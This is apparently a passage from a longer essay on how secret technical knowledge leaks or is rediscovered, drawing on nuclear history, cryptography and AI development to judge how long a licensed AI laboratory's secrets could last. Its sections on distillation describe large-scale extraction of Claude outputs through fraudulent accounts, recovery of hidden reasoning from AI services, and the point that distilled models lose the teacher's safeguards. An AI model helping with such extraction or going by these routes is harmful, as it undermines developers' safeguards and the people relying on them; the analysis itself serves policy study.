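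In 1960, Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that a country like Sweden would need about five years to make bomb material with centrifuges. A country like Brazil would need about six and a half years, and one like Egypt would need about eight, with help from an industrial country. In a 1964 revision, found in documents from the National Security Archive, the company estimated that an industrial country would need eight years, and that some technical knowledge of the American work would cut this by three years, to five.

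Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained much more than partial information. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates the start of Khan's job with a Dutch centrifuge contractor to May 1972. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant with his employers' consent, though he had no clearance for it. In 1974 he was given German centrifuge documents to translate and had 16 days with them unsupervised. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of archive material on the case, adds that he was allowed to take documents home and that he asked colleagues to photograph drawings. The Dutch moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. Two months later he left for Pakistan with blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

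Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. Aftergood (2009), in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, quotes Khan as saying that the country reached 90% enrichment by early 1983 and had a weapon ready in December 1984. So a trained engineer with three years' exposure to the work, blueprints and a list of suppliers still needed about seven years to reach weapons-grade uranium. That is within the range Union Carbide had guessed for countries starting without these advantages. The estimates were guesses, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that Khan's theft saved a decade. Burr points out that espionage alone would not have been enough, and that Khan's people had to buy equipment abroad through secret networks.

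In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) goes further and argues that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. Kemp studied the history of about twenty programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Some programs were tiny, such as Australia's, which began in the 1960s with two engineers and had three to six researchers for its first three years. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with what a centrifuge requires. The remaining difficulty is running a research program at all, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do.

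Kemp's evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument, in which centrifuge skills pass only from person to person, because small teams on different continents acquired them by themselves. They succeeded because they had good engineers and the freedom to fail until something worked. The teams needed time to learn the skills specific to centrifuges, like the Iranians' lesson about gloves, but they were able to learn them. This suggests that an outsider's general competence matters more than contact with the people who did it first.

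### When the organization is the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a related conclusion about biological weapons in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people for decades but achieved far less than those resources would suggest. Secrecy kept teams from learning from one another, and rigid management made it harder to solve problems together. When work moved to another institute, written instructions were not enough, and the new site needed people from the old one. Skill therefore depended on the group as well as its members, and a single defector could carry away only part of it.

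When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried most about individuals. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked, and its grants reached tens of thousands of people. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the center later moved to Kazakhstan.

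Evaluations of the grants were mixed. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, noted that officials could monitor the funded projects but knew little about what the scientists did with the rest of their time. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 study. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is the best evidence that the money helped, though the survey measured only what scientists said they would consider.

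The feared mass departure of former Soviet weapons scientists never happened. Carrigan notes that the re-employment programs made slow progress, so their grants can't fully explain why. Successful nuclear programs have almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom trained abroad. While Western governments watched for Russian scientists leaving, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. In at least one apparent exception, Dennis reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, whom the American programs seem to have missed. A laboratory that closely screens its departing staff may be losing more know-how through its visitors and trainees.

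### How much of AI training is tacit?

Training a large AI model involves some of the judgment that weapons designers described. In 2022 Meta published its logbook from training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the model's error suddenly jumped, they went back to an earlier point in the run and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They had to decide on the spot when to step in and what to change.

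But the logbook also shows that people can write much of this down. A nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it, and the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed never saw in detail what went on inside. AI researchers can record every number in a training run and try an idea on a small model in an afternoon. They can turn hunches into rules much faster than bomb designers could, and so can outsiders with enough chips. Only the largest runs are as rare and expensive as nuclear tests, and experience is probably hardest to replace there.

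The Chinese company DeepSeek is a rough counterpart to Kemp's centrifuge programs. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work. The company still built models close to the best American ones. But its researchers could read a large published literature, which a ban would presumably cut off. It is unclear how well such a team would do if the leading laboratories published nothing.

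### Staff who change employers

AI companies behave as if people carry something valuable. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. High pay doesn't show how much of the value is secret know-how, since companies also pay for talent that doesn't depend on having seen a rival's code.

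Courts can do little about tacit know-how. Trade-secret law protects information that a company can identify, but leaves employees free to use their general skill. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI over the hiring of several former xAI employees. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it described what the employees had done and not any wrongdoing by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to amend it. Companies mostly sue over files because copying them leaves evidence, and there is usually nothing to show a judge when a researcher just remembers which experiments failed.

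Employers could instead use non-compete terms to stop people from joining a rival for a time, but California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide, but a Texas court blocked the rule in 2024 and the commission dropped its appeal the next year. British law is more permissive of non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year and paying them during that time.

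A researcher's knowledge can lose much of its value in a year when thousands of others are working on the same problems. Under a ban, far fewer people would be working on them, so a licensed laboratory's methods would go out of date more slowly. Like Zippe, its departing staff could still be ahead of everyone else after years of cooling off. A more effective ban would therefore require the laboratory to restrict departing staff for longer.

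### When a machine has the skill

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi counted tacit knowledge among the main obstacles to artificial intelligence. Programmers then mostly had to state a skill as rules before a machine could use it, and nobody can state the rules for riding a bicycle. Today's models learn from examples and practice, much as an apprentice does, so they can learn skills that no one has put into words. The skill is then stored in the model's weights, which people can copy in minutes even though they still can't read the skill from them.

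The argument about uninvention depends on unwritten know-how being hard to move because it exists only in people who took years to acquire it. AI agents remove that constraint. If an agent can write training code, run experiments and learn to recognize a failing run, a thousand copies of it can be working the same day. Someone who steals its weights gets part of the developer's research capacity along with the product. Even an outsider who steals nothing can use a publicly available agent to supply the general engineering competence that Libya lacked. Agents also leave logs, including records of failed experiments that a human team would often not have written up.

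How much know-how travels only with people depends on how much of the work AI agents can do unaided. Nuclear weapons designers had programs that did nearly all their arithmetic, but still needed years of experience to know when not to trust them. Older staff recalled that during the voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, people increasingly believed their calculations, especially young staff whose seniors had left. Researchers could similarly get less practice if their laboratory handed its experiments to AI agents. A departing researcher would then have less know-how to take along, and more of what the laboratory knew would be in files that a spy could copy.

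## What outsiders infer without a leak

Outsiders can learn about a restricted program even if no file leaves it and nobody resigns. They may see it succeed, notice that its researchers have stopped publishing, or compare two versions of a document it has released. Soviet physicists did all three in the 1940s, and AI companies now learn about one another in similar ways.

### Hiroshima

When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the Soviet government had been receiving reports on the bomb project for almost four years but had assigned few people to its own. Two weeks later, Stalin put the work under a special committee that was chaired by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and could draw on the whole Soviet economy. David Holloway's history of the Soviet program cites an American intelligence estimate that the program employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people by 1950, most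 of them in uranium mining.

One fact can settle whether to invest, even if it contains no technical detail. Suppose a project costs 100 units and would be worth 300 if it succeeded. A government that wants to come out ahead on average should go ahead if

probability of success × value of success > cost

If the government's advisers put the chance of success at 25%, the expected value is 75 and the government should not pursue the project. Once another country has succeeded, the chance is much closer to 100%, so the expected value approaches 300 and the government should go ahead.

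The same fact changes how a team should interpret its own failures. Suppose physicists think there is a 50% chance that a type of reactor can work and that, if it can, each serious attempt has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. After three failures, they should lower their estimate that it can work to about 23%, and they might sensibly stop. If they know that somebody has built such a reactor, they should conclude from the same three failures only that they are making a mistake. German physicists would presumably have rechecked their measurements of graphite if they had known that an American graphite reactor was running.

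The Soviet program expanded partly because Hiroshima showed that a bomb worked, but also because it showed Stalin how much a bomb was worth, and because the end of the war freed engineers and factories. A government can commit to building a bomb without seeing one work, as the United States did after hearing the British calculations. According to Ord, it spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the project as in the three before. But the Americans trusted the British physicists, whereas Beria suspected that his own spies' reports might be a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its money, a suspicion he could not have about an explosion over a city.

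### The silence of the journals

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. They announced the result in an American journal, and no American responded. Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, later said the silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a quotation in JF Ptak Science Books.

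By 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. American physicists had been withholding their fission papers since 1940, partly because the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged them to. Flerov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too. The Nuclear Museum lists a letter to Kurchatov from the same year.

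Outsiders can learn from a halt in publication if papers had been appearing steadily. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner reviewed about a hundred papers on fission from the year after its discovery, or roughly eight a month. If papers appeared at random at that rate, a month without any would occur about once in 3,000 months, so a reader who found several empty months in a row could rule out chance. Readers could learn even more from the missing names, because a physicist who stops publishing altogether has probably taken up other work, and a list of such people gives an idea of the program's size and interests.

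But Flerov could not tell from the silence what the Americans had found. The best clue to plutonium was the neptunium paper, which the Americans had published before the silence began. The Soviet leadership also learned little from Flerov's letter, because several spies had reported the Western projects by early 1942. Scientific Russia dates Flerov's recall from the front to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The silence mattered more to physicists like Flerov, who had no access to the spies' reports.

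### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, released an official account of it by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes the account as an administrative history combined with the basic science behind the bomb. The scientists wanted citizens to have the facts needed to debate atomic policy, while the Army wanted to make public what people could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Groves's staff drew up the first rules for declassifying nuclear information to decide what Smyth could include.

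Groves was willing to reveal the general outline, including which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. He thought anyone could soon piece this together from the newspapers, so he concentrated on protecting the details. Critics at the time thought the outline was more valuable than the details, because it showed another country where to start, and a country that had started would work out the details for itself. The critics had a point, since Kurchatov's physicists had needed only the outline to work out a reactor layout.

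The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the first edition, and Princeton University Press published a tidier one in September. The Princeton edition omitted a sentence from the first about "poisoning", the buildup in a reactor of fission products that absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The sentence revealed that unforeseen poisoning had almost prevented the big reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret when he allowed it into the first edition.

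The Soviet Union soon published a careful Russian translation, based mainly on the Princeton edition but with the missing sentence included word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail, and that the Americans had to assume he had noticed everything they hoped he would miss. The deletion had shown that somebody in Washington considered the sentence dangerous.

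The cut was also futile, since the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence. And the translation does not show that the warning saved the Soviets any time. Publishers of sensitive research can still learn from this to make their cuts before the first release, because a reader who has only the censored version may not suspect a cut that comparing the two versions would reveal in minutes.

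### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and that results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time on each problem. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

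OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, data or amount of compute, and its charts of the model's improvement had no numbers on the compute axis. It also hid o1's reasoning, except in a few worked examples, and showed users only a summary, giving competitive advantage as one reason. But programmers who paid for access could see how much hidden text o1 had produced for each answer, because OpenAI charged for it.

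Outsiders immediately began guessing how OpenAI had done it. In a talk that November, Alexander Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University described four possible methods. Some involved a separate model to grade each step or an elaborate search through possible solutions. The simplest was to let the model try a problem many times, check the final answers and train it on the successful attempts.

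DeepSeek showed that something close to this simplest method was enough. It previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1, and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025. Unlike OpenAI, it published the weights, let users read the model's reasoning, and described the method in a paper. The paper also reported that two of the more complicated approaches, grading each step and searching through solutions, had not worked well for DeepSeek, so readers could avoid trying them.

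The core experiment started from V3, DeepSeek's ordinary language model. V3 attempted each problem several times, and a program scored every attempt, mainly by checking the final answer. DeepSeek then computed for each attempt

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and each right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%.

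How DeepSeek got there so fast is disputed. It was well prepared, since it had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said after the release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that it had trained V3 on web pages, some of which contained answers written by those models.

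A year later, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original R1, though they may have contributed to updates DeepSeek later released under the same names. The list also does not include o1. Distilling an older model such as GPT-4o could have improved V3's ordinary answers, but it would not explain how DeepSeek learned to train a model to reason.

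Most likely, DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning and learned from o1 which direction would work. OpenAI's announcement had named the kind of training, and o1's scores showed that it was worth the expense. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, competitors couldn't copy it directly, but they could still produce their own.

### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, developers collect the answers of one model, the teacher, and use them as training text for another, the student. The student trains on them as on any other text, and the training reduces a sum over the words of each answer:

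loss = −Σ log (probability the student gave to the teacher's actual next word)

The loss falls as the student model assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers. If those answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns the steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and notes that leading companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

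In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers several times of distilling American models. In February OpenAI wrote to a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to do so, according to Defense One (2026). The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo that named no companies. In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

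In September, Anthropic raised its count in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the figures for five of them. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Average per day |
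|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figure for Alibaba is more than five times what Anthropic told the senators, although the two periods overlap. Either the campaign grew very quickly or the first count missed much of it. The numbers do not measure how much the students learned. An AI agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and some of the traffic served other purposes. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own AI research, and the security agencies report that MiniMax used it for ordinary programming.

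China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the campaign to American unease about Chinese open models.

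The case of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, also drew objections. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it with outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. The security agencies repeated the accusation in September. Anthropic's records make it hard to believe there was no large-scale collection, but only Anthropic can check them fully, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

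### How much ability distillation transfers

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the outputs often rated the imitations as highly as the original. But the imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style, and they hardly improved on tests of knowledge and skill, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

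Reasoning transferred much better. DeepSeek tested this on an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 brought the model to 47% on the 2024 AIME. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples written by R1 brought it to 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning alone and took far less computation.

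A few examples can be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. A thousand worked solutions can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed. The examples trained it to apply that knowledge in long, careful arguments. This also explains the earlier failures, because the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained contained less knowledge.

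The companies in the table collected far more than a thousand examples. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can produce large gains in programming, reasoning and work as an agent with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. However, the White House conceded in its memo that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A student model also gets the teacher's abilities without learning how the teacher's developers produced them, so it needs new answers when a better teacher comes out.

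Distillation depends on access to the teacher's outputs. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Models on sale are harder to protect. Researchers found that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services, according to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. But 1% of 151 million exchanges is still about 1.5 million, which could be useful if a thousand good examples are enough to bring out a skill.

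### A rumor about fluid flow

News of progress can get out before there is a product to study. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The question is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

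The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on the problem but had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can break down without any outside force.

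The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can hear which method looks promising without seeing any of the work. OpenAI's internal records of when it started on the problem, and why it chose its approach, might settle the matter. If Buckmaster is right, a rumor spared OpenAI the slowest part of the research, deciding what to try, and its agents did the rest in under four days. But a company with 10,000 agents can attack every famous problem without a hint. Mathematicians also already knew that the problem was important and which methods others had tried, so a rumor about it might be less useful than one about an obscure technique for training AI.

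### A laboratory that announces nothing

If a licensed laboratory released no models or results, outsiders could not distill or study its models, but they could still estimate its computing capacity. A data center that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Newer chips would perform several times more, but anyone who could estimate the electricity use from the power connection or cooling equipment would know roughly how large a model the laboratory could train.

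Former colleagues would also notice who had joined the laboratory and what those people had worked on before, much as Soviet physicists noticed the missing names. A sudden round of hiring in one specialty would suggest that the laboratory had found something in that field. A jump in its budget or an urgent order for an unusual kind of chip would also suggest a discovery. The laboratory could hide some of this by keeping its budget steady and hiring in many fields at once, but it would then spend money on work it did not need. It would also reveal less by staying silent from the start than by publishing for two years and then stopping.

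The hardest signals to suppress would come from the government, which licenses the laboratory partly to act on its findings. Suppose the ban forbids training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the laboratory discovers a method that produces a dangerous agent with a tenth of that. Officials would have to lower the limit to 10<sup>24</sup>, and everyone who read the new rule could guess that somebody had found a method that needs less compute. They would then know that the method was worth looking for and about how much compute it took, though not how it worked. Officials could avoid this by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, but they would then sometimes forbid harmless work, and a dangerous discovery might come well before the next scheduled cut.

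## Independent rediscovery and how long a secret lasts

A laboratory that gives outsiders nothing to observe can still lose a secret, because somebody else may make the same discovery. Guards and vetting cannot prevent this. The risk depends mainly on how many capable people are looking and how much of the groundwork is already public. An American weapons laboratory ran an experiment in the 1960s that gives some idea of how large the risk is.

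### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the next one, which they called the "Nth country". That spring the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. According to records from the National Security Archive, the design had to be powerful enough that a few such weapons would change a small nation's foreign relations.

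The physicists could read anything in the open literature and had unclassified help with computing. They received security clearances because the law made any design they produced secret from the start, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

Livermore expected the work to take a year. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report that December, after about three person-years of work, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it interested them more, and thought they could have finished the other type much sooner.

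It is still unclear whether the bomb would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. Frank also told officials that the experiment had succeeded. But the government has blacked out most of the technical evaluation, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the legible fragments are mostly critical. Livermore's calculations differed from the physicists' figures, and its two reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. Frank's statement, which came out later, counts against this, but the calculations that would settle the question remain secret.

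The experiment also left out most of the work of making a bomb, since nobody produced bomb material or built any parts. One appendix estimated that the plants for the material would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Frank placed the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design. They also knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors that the Los Alamos scientists had not had. If the design was sound, then by the mid-1960s keeping bomb designs secret added about three person-years of work for a capable newcomer.

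### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a discovery secret for 27 years, but outsiders rediscovered it after about six. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In a classified report of January 1970, the GCHQ engineer James Ellis showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them. For more than three years, neither Ellis nor his colleagues could find a mathematical operation that would do this. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening.

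In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. To send a message, the sender turns it into a number M and calculates

coded message = the remainder when M<sup>N</sup> is divided by N

Anyone can do this calculation, but reversing it requires p and q, and nobody knew a practical way to work them out from a large N. A few months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Researchers at American universities then made the same three discoveries.

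| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for locking and unlocking | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption based on prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

Three rediscoveries in a combined 12 years of secrecy is a rate of about one every four years. GCHQ's staff kept its work secret until the agency revealed it in December 1997, but this made no difference to the spread of the method.

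Other cryptographic secrets lasted longer. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, some 16 years later. Historians can compare the dates of discovery and rediscovery only after the agency or company opens its files, and some discoveries may still be secret because nobody outside has made them. The known cases therefore probably make rediscovery look faster than it is.

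### A formula for the life of a secret

A simple formula combines leaks with rediscovery. Suppose that n people hold a secret, that each of them leaks it at an average rate of λ a year, and that outsiders rediscover it at a rate of ρ a year. In a short time Δt the chance of losing the secret is about (nλ + ρ)Δt. To last t years, the secret has to survive every short interval in turn, and multiplying all those chances gives

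chance of surviving t years = exp(−(nλ + ρ)t)

The mean life of the secret is 1 ÷ (nλ + ρ) years.

Suppose 500 people know a secret, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year (λ = 0.001), and outsiders would take two years on average to rediscover it (ρ = 0.5). The leaks add up to 0.5 a year, so the total rate is 1 and the mean life is one year. The secret has a 37% chance of surviving the first year and a 14% chance of surviving two. If the laboratory tells only 50 people, the total rate falls to 0.55 and the mean life rises to 1.8 years. Even with a single holder, the mean life would be only about two years, because outsiders would still be working on the problem.

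A ban on outside research would lower ρ. The table, also illustrative, shows what happens if it cuts ρ to a tenth.

| People who know | Rediscoveries per year (ρ) | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 year |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.8 years |
| 500 | 0.05 | 1.8 years |
| 50 | 0.05 | 10 years |

Strict internal secrecy or an effective ban alone makes a secret last less than a year longer, but the two together make it last ten times as long. Strict secrecy would therefore help a licensed laboratory under such a ban much more than it helps an AI company today.

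The value of λ in the example is close to the rate at Los Alamos. The technical staff there eventually numbered about 3,000. If it averaged 1,500 over two and a half years, the four known spies amount to about one per thousand staff per year.

In a 2016 *PLOS ONE* paper on whether large conspiracies could stay hidden, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a much lower rate. He based it on three that had been exposed: the NSA's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over FBI forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people at NASA would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. A group of 500 would leak about once in 500 years, so almost all the risk to its secret would come from rediscovery.

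Grimes deliberately chose high figures for the number of people involved, which makes the rate per person low. The cases also measure public exposure, but a spy can pass a secret to one government without the public hearing of it for fifty years. Grimes's formula has no term for rediscovery. In place of nλ it uses 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is each person's chance of leaking in a year. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but Grimes's term cannot exceed 1, so the formula implausibly gives ten million conspirators a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year.

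The simpler formula also has weaknesses. It assumes that people leak independently, but several of the Los Alamos spies shared political views, and a quarrel over policy could turn many researchers against a laboratory at once. It counts a secret as lost as soon as one outsider has it, even if that person lacks the chips to use it. It also covers only one secret at a time. A laboratory with 20 secrets, each with a mean life of a year, would lose the first after about 18 days on average if the losses were independent.

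The least realistic assumption is that ρ stays constant. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. Ord finds that only one other physicist, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, had the idea in the next five years. In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each realized a chain reaction might be possible. Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish that spring. A licensed laboratory's secret could similarly be safe for years and then become obvious to every expert because of one paper on another subject.

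### How fast technology reaches rivals

For a paper published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in 13 industries to find out how long industrial secrets last. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year they learned in detail how a new product worked. Processes took somewhat longer to leak than products, which a rival can buy and take apart. Rivals got the information from staff who changed jobs, through suppliers and customers, and at conferences.

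A mean life of about a year matches the first row of the table, though the survey results don't distinguish leaks from rediscovery. The companies were also guessing, since a firm rarely knows when its rivals learned something. Rivals who understood a product still had to make it. In a 1981 study of 48 products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

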